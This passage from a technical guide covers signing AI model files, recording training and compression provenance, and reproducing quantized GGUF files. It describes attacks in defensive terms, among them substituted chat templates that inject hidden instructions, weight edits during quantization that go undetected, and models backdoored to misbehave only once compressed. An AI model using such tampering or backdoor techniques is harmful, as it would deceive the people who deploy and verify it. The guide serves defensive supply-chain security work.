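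Now suppose the attacker leaves the six files alone and adds a seventh. All six digests still match, so a verifier that checked only the files listed in the manifest would accept the folder. The verifier also has to look for files that are not listed. The model-signing tool finds them by building a second manifest from the files on disk and comparing the two. An extra file can do harm because loading software often finds files by name. If the folder contained a malicious pickle file beside the safe weights, some programs might load the pickle file.

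This complicates verifying only some of a signed model's files. Hubs often store one model in several file formats, and OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025) lists signing a whole collection and verifying a subset among the aims of model signing. A consumer who checks only a subset should copy those files to an empty folder and load the model from there.

The team can also create a gap by mistake. Suppose the folder also contains a chat template, but the team's signing script collects only the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration. A strict verifier will reject the team's own untouched model because the template is not in the manifest. An engineer in a hurry might add the template to the list of ignored files. The model will then pass, but it will also pass with any template an attacker substitutes, including one that adds hidden instructions to every conversation. The proper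 fix is to sign the model again with the template included.

Ignoring files is sometimes reasonable. IBM tells users who check its Granite models to ignore `.git` and `.gitattributes`, which belong to the version-control program git and are not used to run the model.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The model-signing tool writes its signatures in a format called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present it as a standard that other tools can implement too. An OMS signature file has three layers:

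- An in-toto statement contains the path and digest of each file.
- A DSSE envelope contains the statement and the signature.
- A Sigstore bundle contains the envelope and whatever the verifier needs to check it, such as a certificate and proof of an entry in a transparency log.

Most of this comes from ordinary software signing. CoSAI considered writing the manifest in a format for bills of materials (SPDX) or for the provenance of media files (C2PA), but found that both do more than a model signature needs. It also rejected putting the signature inside the model file, because that would have meant changing every model format, including future ones. A separate signature file works with all of them.

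An OMS signature currently supports only an integrity claim. The format has room for annotations, and its designers hope to add information such as model cards and training data sources, but Maruseac and colleagues describe support for these as still to come. A successful check rules out tampering since training only if the producer signed the model as soon as training finished, although Sigstore's documentation suggests that a successful check is enough.

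### Whose key signs

A verifier needs a reason to believe that a public key belongs to a particular producer. OMS supports several ways to provide one, which differ mainly in what an attacker could do with stolen signing credentials.

The simplest way to sign a model is with a long-lived key. The producer creates a key pair, gives consumers the public key once, and guards the private key for years. Anyone who copies the private key can sign models as the producer until every consumer stops accepting the public key. Withdrawing the key also casts doubt on genuine models signed with it, because a thief can backdate new signatures. The model-signing tool can use a key held in a hardware device that signs on request but does not release the key, so a thief needs continued access to the device to keep signing models.

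An organisational certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named organisation. Consumers who trust the authority will accept the organisation's keys, including replacements, without knowing them in advance. But they depend on the authority to protect its own key, because anyone who holds that key can issue certificates in any name. In October 2026, a compromise of eight keys belonging to the certificate authority eMudhra led to emergency blocks in browsers and other software. Chrome found no fraudulent certificates in the public logs, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). An organisation can avoid public authorities by running its own, but then it has to protect that authority's key.

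Sigstore removes the need to keep a signing key. The signing program creates a new key pair for each signature and uses OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with Google" buttons, to prove the signer's identity. The signer may be a person, identified by an email address, or an automated job, such as a training run. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to the new public key. The certificate lasts roughly ten minutes, as Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains. The program signs the manifest and throws away the private key.

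Consumers usually check the signature long after the certificate has expired, so they need evidence that the producer signed within those ten minutes. A transparency log can provide it. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log to which it can only add entries, and the producer distributes proof of the entry with the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a second benefit: if a rogue insider signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry in the log. This works only if someone at the company checks the log, and Sigstore's documentation tells signers to monitor it for their own identity.

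An attacker targeting Sigstore will therefore go after the login instead of the key. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports a case from ordinary software. The JavaScript registry npm lets projects publish through the identity of an automated job on GitHub. It identified the job's code repository by name, so anyone who registered an abandoned name could publish to the packages still set to accept it. GitHub has since shipped fixes. Consumers who accept models signed by an automated job should watch for the same weakness and prefer a permanent identifier to a name where the system offers one.

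Chainguard, a security company, found a flaw in November 2026 that defeated the ten-minute limit. Sigstore accepted a faulty kind of public key for which one fixed signature is valid for every message. An attacker with a single stolen login token could combine this with the way Sigstore handled timestamps to sign new files indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on the day they received the report. The model-signing tool uses Sigstore's Python library, so teams that rely on the tool should make sure they have the corrected version of the library.

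| Signer identity | What the consumer must know | What a thief can do | Use for private models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The public key | With the key, sign until all consumers reject it | Good: the organisation needs no outside service |
| Organisational certificate | The authority that issued it | With the key, sign until the certificate expires or consumers learn of its withdrawal; with the authority's key, issue certificates in any name | Good, especially with an internal authority |
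| Sigstore certificate | The login identity and its provider | With the login, sign until the owner regains control, leaving log entries; with an old signing key, nothing once the certificate has expired | Public service: the log shows who signed and when. Private service: good, but the organisation has to run it |

A key in a hardware device is probably the best choice for the team. The public Sigstore log would show outsiders when the team had signed something, which some organisations would rather keep private, though it would not reveal the weights. A company with many teams might find a private Sigstore service worth running, because it would not have to distribute and replace a key for each team. A producer that publishes its models has no such secret to protect and benefits when the public watches the log.

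A signature algorithm can also become less secure over time. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had found the cryptographic weaknesses behind a warning from the NSA, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Version 1.1.1 of the model-signing tool accepts only elliptic-curve keys from hardware devices, and the post-quantum standards do not include elliptic-curve algorithms. A producer that expects people to use a model for years should keep its manifests somewhere safe, so that if it has to change signature algorithms, it can sign them again without rehashing the model.

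### Who signs models now

NVIDIA was the first large distributor to sign models routinely. Since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each model with its own certificate just before publication, and the catalogue displays a "Signed" badge. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has a badge on its catalogue page. A valid signature there shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they match what Meta released.

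NVIDIA tells users to download the model, signature and certificate from its own services, so the certificate has the same weakness as a checksum copied from the download page. A user should confirm the certificate once through a separate channel and keep that copy for checking later downloads.

IBM says it has signed every released version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. It uses Sigstore, with an IBM email address as the identity and its own login service as the identity provider. IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns that the feature may change in ways that break existing uses. The package index lists version 1.1.1 of the signing tool as "Alpha", although Maruseac and colleagues consider the format ready for adoption.

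OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype from Kaggle, Google's hub for datasets and models, that automatically signs uploaded models with the uploader's Kaggle identity. The hub checks the signature and displays the result, and users can repeat the check themselves. This would make impersonation harder, since a model from a lookalike account would carry that account's name. It would not help if someone stole a genuine uploader's login. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes the same limit in software registries that sign every upload, where a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

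If the training system signs its models, a missing signature can expose an upload that came from elsewhere. Nesbitt describes the December 2024 compromise of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. The attackers uploaded one batch of malicious releases with a leaked token, and these had no attestations. Investigators could therefore distinguish them from the malicious releases published through the project's own process.

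Hugging Face relies mainly on scanning. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 comparison of model hubs, lists the site's protections as scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and leaked secrets, with further scanners from two security companies. It does not list signature checks among them. Publishers can still upload a signature file with a model, as IBM does, but the consumer has to find the file and run the check.

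Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models, but they are probably a tiny share of the total, since *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about 2 million models on Hugging Face alone. A team choosing a base model may well find no signature. Software registries are further ahead because they have made signing automatic for many projects. The standard publishing tool for PyPI, the Python registry, creates attestations by default for projects that publish through short-lived logins.

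### What hashing costs

Signing a manifest takes milliseconds, so almost all the time goes into hashing the weights. One core of a recent processor can compute SHA-256 at roughly 1 GB per second, so the team's 16 GB model takes about 16 seconds and the compressed 4 GB copy takes about 4. Hashing the four weight files on four cores would cut the 16 seconds to about 4, if the disk could deliver 4 GB per second.

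Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB language model, takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, about 0.33 GB per second, the team's model would take 48 seconds.

Sentry moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), where the weights have to be loaded anyway. It divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks and hashes many blocks at once. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the resulting digests in pairs repeatedly until one digest is left.

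Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, using five models of 270 MB to 8.6 GB. They also hashed the same models with Python's standard library on a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor. The best version of Sentry was 11 to 269 times faster than the processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3, which is slow on ordinary processors. With SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, Sentry's versions were 1.1 to 30 times faster on the A6000. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the speedup reached 52 times with the largest model.

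The comparison somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage, because the baseline hashed each model as one sequential stream, which leaves most of a 64-core processor idle. A program that hashed chunks in parallel, as OMS allows, would narrow the gap. Even so, if a 30-fold gain held for the team's model, checking it would take about half a second instead of 16 seconds. Memory is not an obstacle, since the best version needed only 54 MB beyond the 8.6 GB that GPT2-XL already occupied, although a simpler version needed a second copy of the whole model.

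Sentry hashes the weights in GPU memory, so the tokenizer, configuration and chat template still need an ordinary check. Its tree digest also differs from the plain SHA-256 digest of the same weights file, so the producer has to publish both if consumers want to use both. To sign a model, Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory. Signing there takes only about 9 milliseconds, so the producer gains little by exposing the key. The producer could instead compute the digest on the GPU and send it to a hardware device for signing.

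Sentry can also check datasets. Training programs shuffle their data, which would change an ordinary digest of the whole set, so Sentry hashes each example and adds up the results in a way that does not depend on order. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in batches of 32, checking took 41% of the data-loading time on the ordinary processor and 13% with Sentry. If the team used this for its private dataset, it would discover a poisoned copy only after training on it once, because the total is not complete until all the data has passed through, and it would have to discard the run.

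Spoczynski and Melara propose a similar system for Intel GPUs in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). They say it cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they give no benchmark that names a model, a GPU and a baseline processor. Their figures for ordinary processors are also inconsistent. They say checking one 100 GB model takes several minutes, yet they estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or roughly 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

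They also mention a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte on the GPU. That cannot include moving the weights there, because the connection they describe carries 32 GB per second, or about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte. Their paper is better read as a design than as a measurement. Sentry's results are stronger evidence that GPUs make frequent checks practical, although the largest model in its tests was about half the size of the team's.

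### When to sign and when to verify

CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible and consumers to verify as close as possible to use. OpenSSF names the occasions for verifying: when someone uploads a model to a hub, when someone selects it for deployment, and when it becomes the input to another model. For the team this would mean:

- Verifying the base model after downloading it, and again when the fine-tuning job starts.
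- Signing the fine-tuned weights inside the training job, as its last action.
- Verifying those weights before compression, then signing the compressed file. The new signature shows who compressed the model, but not that the result is faithful to the original, as *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) stresses.
- Signing again on release, if other people will use the model.
- Verifying the compressed model every time a server loads it.

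The training job should sign the files itself, because anyone who can write to the folder between training and signing could replace the weights. If training ends on Friday evening and an engineer signs the files on Monday, the signature would cover any replacement made over the weekend. This risk is realistic. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing, which leaves a similar gap.

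CoSAI recommends signing a model after training and again at release, because the training signature records what came out of training and the release signature records what the organisation decided to publish. If the root digests differ, someone changed the model between the two signings. There may be a good reason, such as a corrected tokenizer, but the team should be able to explain the change.

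Another gap lies between checking a file and loading it, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If the team verifies a model after download and a server loads it three days later, the check does not cover changes made to the file in between. Verifying at load time shortens the gap to seconds but may not close it, because many programs read the file once to hash it and again to load it. An attacker with access to the disk could swap the file between the two reads.

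Spoczynski and Melara want to close this gap by checking and running the model on the same GPU. They are also concerned about attackers who alter the weights on their way to the GPU or in its memory. But their sample PyTorch code hashes the file and then opens it again to load the model, so it still has the gap. A loader should read the file into memory once, hash those bytes, and build the model from the same bytes. Where the loading software does not allow this, the team can copy the model to storage that the server can read but not change, and verify it there before each load. Neither method protects against an attacker who already controls the server, since that person could switch off the check.

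## Recording how a model was trained and converted

The team has to record, as it works, which data and base model it used and whether compression changed the model more than it should have, because a signature on the compressed model does not show these things.

### Training as a build step

In ordinary software, a build turns source code into a program. In October 2023 Google proposed treating a training run as a build and the training data as a dependency, which is anything a build uses but does not create. Under this proposal, SLSA needs no special version for machine learning, though Google expected that describing datasets and pretrained models as dependencies would take more work. Chaudhuri and colleagues apply the same idea to every step that writes a new file, including cleaning a dataset, saving a checkpoint (a copy of the weights partway through training) and compressing a finished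 model.

The format that SLSA recommends for build provenance is a predicate, so it goes inside an in-toto statement. For a training run, the fields would hold the following:

| Field | Contents for a training run | Does the consumer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Digest of the finished weights | Yes, against the files on disk |
| `buildType` | The kind of process, such as the team's standard fine-tuning job, and how to read the other fields | Yes |
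| `externalParameters` | Everything that the person who started the run could choose, such as the code repository and the configuration file | Yes, and an unexpected entry is a reason to reject the model |
| `internalParameters` | Settings that the cluster chose, such as the type and number of GPUs | No, because the consumer already trusts the cluster |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Digests of the inputs: script, datasets, base model, software environment | If the policy restricts the inputs |
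| `builder` | The cluster that ran the job | Yes, together with the key that signed the record |
| `metadata` | Run number, start and finish times | Rarely |
| `byproducts` | Digests of logs and other files useful in an investigation | Rarely |

SLSA advises producers to use few external parameters and to move settings into files under version control. If a team keeps the learning rate, the random seed and the number of passes over the data in a file next to the training script, a consumer who checks the script's version also checks the settings.

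SLSA defines the builder to include all the software, hardware and people that a consumer has to trust to run the job and write the record faithfully. Suppose the team's cluster runs scheduled jobs but also offers interactive sessions, in which an engineer can type commands while the model trains. These two modes need different builder identities, because a consumer might reasonably trust only the scheduled jobs. Consumers should also accept only particular pairs of signer and builder, so that they reject a file attributed to the compression server if its record was signed with the training cluster's key.

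At its highest level, SLSA requires a complete list of external parameters but only a "best effort" at listing dependencies. This gap is tolerable when most of a program's behaviour comes from its own source code. But a model's datasets are also dependencies, and Chaudhuri and colleagues consider them arguably more important than its source code. A training record could therefore meet SLSA's highest level and still omit a dataset that the script downloaded during the run. A consumer who cares about the training data has to ask how the producer compiled the list of dependencies, as well as which level the record meets.

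### What the build levels mean for a training cluster

SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels, which describe how hard it would be to forge the record or interfere with the build. For the team they would mean:

- Build L0: there are no requirements. An engineer trains the model on a workstation and uploads the result.
- Build L1: a record exists and identifies the output by digest. The training script could write it at the end of each run. The record may be incomplete or unsigned and is trivial to forge, but it catches honest mistakes, such as training on last month's dataset.
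- Build L2: a hosted platform generates and signs the record. The team trains on a shared cluster, and the cluster's own software writes down what it ran. Engineers may still find a way to tamper with the record, but they would have to do it deliberately and risk their jobs.
- Build L3: the platform is hardened, so that forging a record would mean exploiting a vulnerability beyond the reach of most attackers.

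SLSA's *Producing artifacts* gives the detailed requirements for L3, several of which conflict with how people normally use training clusters. Each run needs a fresh environment, and no run may influence another. Clusters often keep preprocessed data in a shared folder to save time, and if every job can write to that folder, one job can poison the data the next one reads. L3 also forbids any remote channel into a running job, such as a dashboard that lets an engineer lower the learning rate, unless the record captures what came through it.

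To meet L3, the cluster must also keep the signing key inaccessible to the training script. The job can instead compute the digest as its last action and pass it to a separate signing service, which adds the cluster's information about the run. SLSA allows the job to supply the digest of its own output.

Ready-made platforms that meet these requirements were built for ordinary software. In 2023 Google could recommend them only for models that train without GPUs or similar chips. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models have particular difficulty reaching higher levels because training is long, expensive and hard to isolate. They concluded that the industry needs reusable training services that support such chips and are outside the control of the person starting the run. Tools for writing the records are easier to find. For example, *atlas-cli 0.2.0* generates SLSA provenance for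 models and datasets.

L3 does not protect against a malicious cluster administrator or stop a careless script from fetching data from anywhere on the internet. It also applies to one build at a time, so the team's fine-tune could reach L3 even if its base model came with no record. SLSA's stated reason is that projects would otherwise have to start at the far end of the chain, with the least risky component. This reasoning is much weaker for an open-weight model, because the component at the far end is the base model, where nearly all the training took place. A policy therefore needs a separate requirement for the base model.

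### Where training differs from a build

Source code normally sits in a version-control system that keeps every change, but datasets often do not. As Chaudhuri and colleagues point out, people clean, copy and extend a dataset without giving it a new version number, so two runs on "the support dataset" may have used different data. The usual remedy is a snapshot, a copy that nobody may change, with its own digest. Google gives each version of a dataset a unique identifier, which its data-loading software can use to link a job to the exact version the job read. Each cleaning step should produce a new dataset with its own record and a link to the original.

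Snapshots take up storage, and they suit data that arrives in batches better than logs that grow continuously. They can also conflict with privacy obligations. If the team has to delete a customer's messages from an old snapshot, the remaining data no longer matches the digest in the training record, so nobody can check that record against the data again.

Some public datasets contain only web addresses, from which each user downloads the images or pages. A digest of such a list fixes the addresses but not their contents, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can put new content at an old address without changing the digest. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* offers a better record, in which signed manifests designed for media files can pair each address with a digest of its contents. A downloader can then reject changed files but cannot recover files that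 have disappeared, so the training record still has to state which items the team obtained.

A producer also has to choose how finely to identify the data. A single digest for a whole dataset is easy to record, but it does not on its own show whether a particular document was included. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes hashing every document, combining the digests in a Merkle tree and signing the digest at its root. To show that one document was in a collection of 15 million, the producer would reveal about 24 other digests, which total less than a kilobyte, and none of the other documents. The proposed tree cannot easily prove that a document was absent, and changing one character of a document gives it a different digest. The signed root also does not show that the producer trained on that collection. Showing that would require separate proof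 that the recorded run took place.

People influence a model too, by labelling examples and by rating its answers during training. A malicious rater can reward bad answers. The team could treat each batch of labels as a dataset and record the raw examples, the instructions, the date and a code for each labeller. If one labeller turned out to be dishonest, the team could find every model trained on that person's work. The record would not show that the labels were correct, and Chaudhuri and colleagues doubt that people can review large, frequently updated datasets thoroughly. C2PA adds that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order of the examples or how they are split between training and testing. It recommends a signed record of each split.

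Most software builds finish in minutes or hours, but a large training run can last for weeks and restart several times after hardware failures. Some training software also lets engineers add data or code to a job while it is running. A record with only a start and finish time omits these restarts and additions. C2PA instead treats each checkpoint as a separate model, made from the previous checkpoint and the data used since. On every restart, the job can check that it is loading the checkpoint it saved, so an attacker cannot swap in another while the job is down.

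Google's signing library can sign checkpoints, but Chaudhuri and colleagues left the feature off by default because checkpoints are huge and signing them causes delays. The delay looks manageable for the team. A checkpoint that training can resume from contains the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, so for an 8-billion-weight model it might be around 100 GB. One processor core would hash that in about 100 seconds, and training could continue in the meantime. Large producers with much bigger models may prefer to sign only the checkpoints they might restart from or release.

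A chain of checkpoints still depends on the builder's honesty, because training can rarely be repeated exactly and an outsider usually cannot audit a checkpoint by rebuilding it. By contrast, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* reports that independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system byte for byte.

Much of the work around training also consists of improvised steps that no script captures. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to record it:

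- Add logging to the software that loads datasets and saves models. This misses anything that a job reads or writes by another route.
- Extract the record from low-level logs of every file access. These logs are complete, but it is often hard to tell which dataset or model a given file belonged to.
- Run each job in a sandbox that permits access only to declared inputs and outputs. This gives the best record, but the organisation has to make everyone use it.

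The sandbox is realistic for the team, which has one fine-tuning job with a handful of known inputs. A research laboratory where hundreds of people try new methods every week would probably have to start with logging.

### The team's training record

Written out in words, with details made up for the example, the record of the team's run might read:

- Output: the fine-tuned model whose manifest has the root digest `4be1...90c7`.
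- Process: the team's standard fine-tuning job.
- Choices made by the engineer: the team's training repository and the configuration file for customer support.
- Code: the training script at commit `7d19...e04a`, with the learning rate, random seed and other settings in the same repository.
- Data: the snapshot `0c58...f6b2`, which has its own record of sources, cleaning steps and labellers.
- Environment: the container image `b8e2...5d10`, which holds PyTorch and every other package, on eight GPUs.
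- Base model: the weights `a73f...21de`, with their download address. The producer's signature passed on 2 November 2026. The producer published no provenance.
- Run: number 212, from 3 to 4 November 2026, with one restart from a checkpoint that the job verified.
- Builder and signer: the training cluster in scheduled mode, signed by the cluster's own service.
- Kept for investigations: digests of the training log and of the checkpoint.

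The base model's entry needs the most care because its signature supports only an integrity claim and does not show how the producer made the files. Even if the model card describes the training data in detail, the team should not state that description as fact in its own signed record, because it would be vouching for something it never saw. The team can instead store the card and record its digest, labelled as the producer's unsigned description.

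A consumer who follows the record back from `4be1...90c7` will reach `a73f...21de` and find a signature but nothing earlier. If the record notes this, the consumer won't wonder whether a document is missing. However, a model's acceptance should not depend on the note, because verifiers ignore fields they do not recognise. A policy that rejects any model marked "no provenance" would accept the same model if the verifier did not recognise the mark. The policy should instead require provenance for the base model, or make an explicit exception for this digest.

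### Other formats for the record

An AI bill of materials is a list of components that MITRE recommends for tracing vulnerabilities, and it is also the natural place to check licences. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. C2PA notes that SPDX 2.3 files have no signature, so an attacker can edit both a component and the checksum listed for it. CycloneDX has an optional signature field, and a producer can put a bill in either format inside a signed in-toto statement or protect it with a C2PA manifest, so Sharif's similar criticism of both formats is somewhat too broad.

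Chaudhuri and colleagues question whether a separate AI bill of materials is necessary, because they think SLSA provenance can hold the same supply-chain information and the rest usually appears in the model card. They add that they might change their minds. One practical advantage of a bill of materials is that it describes the whole deployed system, while each provenance record covers a single step.

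C2PA manifests are signed by design. They describe a file's "ingredients", each with its own digest and possibly its own manifest, which suits datasets of images or videos that already have C2PA records. One example in the guidance specifies SHA-1, an old hash function that anyone copying the example should replace, because researchers have constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 digest.

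The Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM), proposed in 2025, combines the two approaches. It adds signed statements about each component to a bill of materials and defines how those statements carry forward to other components built from that component.

Sharif's proposal has the widest scope. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and it has no formal standing there. The first version appeared in March 2026 and a second in August. The March version defines a chain of five signed records, for the training data, the weights, the compressed weights, the deployment and each answer from the model. Each record contains the digest of the one before, so an auditor could trace an answer back to the training data.

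The chain records little about training. The record for the weights has fields for the model's size and type and a link to the data, but none for the training script, settings, software environment or base model, so the team could not use it to show that its model is a fine-tune of someone else's. The digest of the weights also leaves out the tokenizer and the chat template. The sample data record includes claims that everything is licensed and that screening found no poisoned documents. A signature on such a record shows who made those claims but does not verify them.

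| Format | Question it answers | Signed? |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | Which process made this file, where and from which inputs? | Required from Build L2 |
| SPDX or CycloneDX bill of materials | What does this system contain, and under which licences? | Not by default |
| C2PA manifest | Which files is this dataset or model made from, and has anyone altered them? | Always |
| Trusted AI Bill of Materials | What does the system contain, and who vouches for each part? | Yes |
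| IETF draft | Which data, weights and deployment are behind this answer? | Yes, at every stage |

The team would do best to write SLSA provenance for each step and generate a bill of materials from those records, because the two would soon become inconsistent if people filled them in by hand.

### Fine-tunes, adapters and merged models

Any operation that changes the weights produces a new artifact, which needs its own digest and a record containing the digest of its parent. C2PA points out that several versions of a large model are often in use at once, each with its own customised descendants, so the parent's name alone may not show which version someone started from. Digests remove this ambiguity and help to trace the descendants of a model that turns out to be compromised.

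The team could have trained an adapter instead of changing all 16 GB of weights. An adapter is a separate file that works only with the base model it was trained on. Its record lists the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, as for any other fine-tune. C2PA suggests two ways to describe the deployed combination. The producer can call the adapter a fine-tuned model, which relies on readers knowing that it needs its base. Or the producer can list the adapter and the base as two models working together, which is clearer but mentions the base twice. Either way, the verifier on the server has to check both files, since swapping either would change the model's answers. If the team later folds the adapter into the base weights, the result is a third artifact whose parents are the base and the adapter.

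People also merge models by combining the weights of several fine-tunes, for example by taking 70% of each weight from a customer-support model and 30% from a coding model. The record has to include each parent's digest and proportion. SLSA's list of dependencies is unordered, so the proportions belong in the parameters, each next to its model's name or digest. Sharif's March format allows only one predecessor per record, so it cannot describe a merge.

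Merging usually involves no randomness and takes far less computation than training. A consumer with both parent models can therefore repeat the merge and compare the results, which is better evidence than a signer's word. But a merged model inherits any gaps in its parents' records. If one parent has a complete record and the other has none, the consumer knows the origin of only one set of weights.

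### Signed weights and the compressed file people run

It seems that a consumer could check compression just as easily, by compressing the signed weights in the same way and seeing whether the digests match. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai, October 2026) examines how often this would work for GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. The person who compresses a model into a GGUF file is usually not the person who trained it.

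To compress a model, llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks. It stores each weight as a short whole number and each block with a scale, so that multiplying the two gives roughly the original weight. For most types of compression it searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. It can also use a calibration file, made by running the model on sample text, which shows the weights that matter most. The result depends on five things:

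- the original weights;
- the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor (an array of weights within the model);
- the calibration file, if there is one;
- the tokenizer, chat template and other parts that are not weights;
- the environment, meaning the version of llama.cpp, how someone compiled it and the processor it ran on.

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained a model file. For each of these, they read the header of a representative file and searched the model card. A third party could not have found all the inputs needed to recreate any of the 198 files exactly. The original weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148, but no file or card fully recorded the environment. Nineteen cards gave the llama.cpp version, and none gave the compiler or processor.

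The zero is partly a result of the test's design. GGUF has no field for the environment, so no file could have passed on its header alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also tried to recreate ten published files, one four-bit and one eight-bit file from each of five repositories. Four repositories had Qwen models and one had an IBM Granite model, and all five came from a publisher who discloses more than most. The table shows how many tensors in the four-bit files matched exactly on an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs and servers.

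| Model | Tensors matched using the model card alone | Tensors matched with the full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 263 of 363 | 363 of 363 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 (the card's recipe was already right) |

The cards named a standard type of compression, but for four of the five models the publisher had given some tensors a different precision. Anyone can read these precisions from the header of the finished file, and adding them made all four files match. The older Qwen2.5-7B file never matched, probably because the version of llama.cpp used to make it was tailored to the processor it was compiled on. Including the eight-bit files, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of the eight Qwen files on x86 and both Granite files.

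On arm64, the kind of processor in recent Macs, Liu and Tsai recreated only five of the eight Qwen files, and the four-bit files among those needed a particular compiler setting. When a program multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the processor can round after each operation or combine them and round once. The results sometimes differ in the last digit, which can be enough to change the scale chosen for a block. In a separate test with another Qwen model, the default builds for the two processors gave different files for three of four compression types. All four matched once they turned off the combined operation. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 10.744 to 10.750, within the margin of error.

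The calibration file was harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the same weights and sample text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet compressing with the recomputed file changed 141 of 335 tensors. A consumer therefore needs the original file, and the record should contain its digest.

Differences like these can let a dishonest compressor hide deliberate changes. Liu and Tsai compared honest variation with deliberate changes in a model with 1.5 billion weights. They found that a consumer who did not know the original environment would have to tolerate so much variation that an attacker could change about two million weights by one step each without exceeding it. A more careful attacker needs far fewer changes. By making small edits to the numbers for a single word, Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of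 hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected the edits. Similar edits worked on a second prompt and failed on a third. The per-layer error limits in Sharif's draft are a similar check, and a careful edit could stay within them too.

Spot checks do not solve the problem either. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of the size that Liu and Tsai would check. If an attacker alters *m* of *N* blocks and a consumer recomputes *k* of them at random, the chance of missing every altered block is at most about e^(−km/N). With 100 altered blocks, the consumer would have to recompute about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. If fewer blocks were altered, the consumer would have to check even more, so recomputing the whole file is simpler.

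Liu and Tsai propose the following remedy:

1. llama.cpp makes the reproducible compiler setting its default. Someone had already submitted this change to the project, but it was still waiting for approval in September 2026.
2. The person who compresses a model signs a record of all five inputs, with digests of the original weights and the calibration file.
3. Independent parties repeat the compression and publish signed results, whether or not they match, in a transparency log.
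4. Users look up the result in the log instead of repeating the work.

In SLSA's format, a producer can list the calibration file as a dependency and the compiler setting as a parameter, but may leave both out. The team's compression record should include them, because nobody could recreate the 4 GB file from the program version and settings alone.

The team controls both the original and the compressed model, so it can act without waiting for anyone else. It could compress the weights on two machines with the same setting and release the file only if the results match. The calibration file should be in the same folder on both machines, because llama.cpp writes the folder's path into the compressed file, so different paths would change the file's digest even if the weights were identical. A match would show that neither machine had altered the weights on its own, but it would not reveal a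 malicious version of llama.cpp installed on both.

Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp on ordinary processors, with models of up to 14 billion weights. Methods that compress on a GPU may not be repeatable. Liu and Tsai's remedy also assumes that the producer of the original weights is honest. In 2025 Egashira and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which a producer prepares a model that behaves normally at full precision but harmfully once compressed. Everyone who performs the compression correctly gets the same harmful file, so all the digests match. Tests on the original model would not reveal the harmful behaviour, so the team needs to test the compressed one.

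## Attesting the results of an evaluation

Records of training and compression do not show how a model behaves, so the team also has to test it. A customer who relies on the results needs to know which weights the team tested and how. A property claim, signed as an attestation, can tie the results to those weights and the test method.

### From a test run to a signed statement

Suppose the team tests its fine-tuned model with 1,000 prompts that ask for harmful help, and a grading program decides whether each answer is unsafe. To produce an attestation, the test system would:

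1. Check the model's files against their signed manifest and load that copy.
2. Compute digests of the test set, the test program and the settings.
3. Run every item and save the prompts, answers and grades in a file.
4. Count the failures, then calculate the score and its uncertainty.
5. Write an in-toto statement with the model's root digest as its subject and the results in its predicate.
6. Send the statement to a signing service that holds the evaluator's key.

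No one should have to copy numbers by hand between these steps, because if an engineer types the score in from a spreadsheet, the signature protects whatever they typed, including any mistakes.

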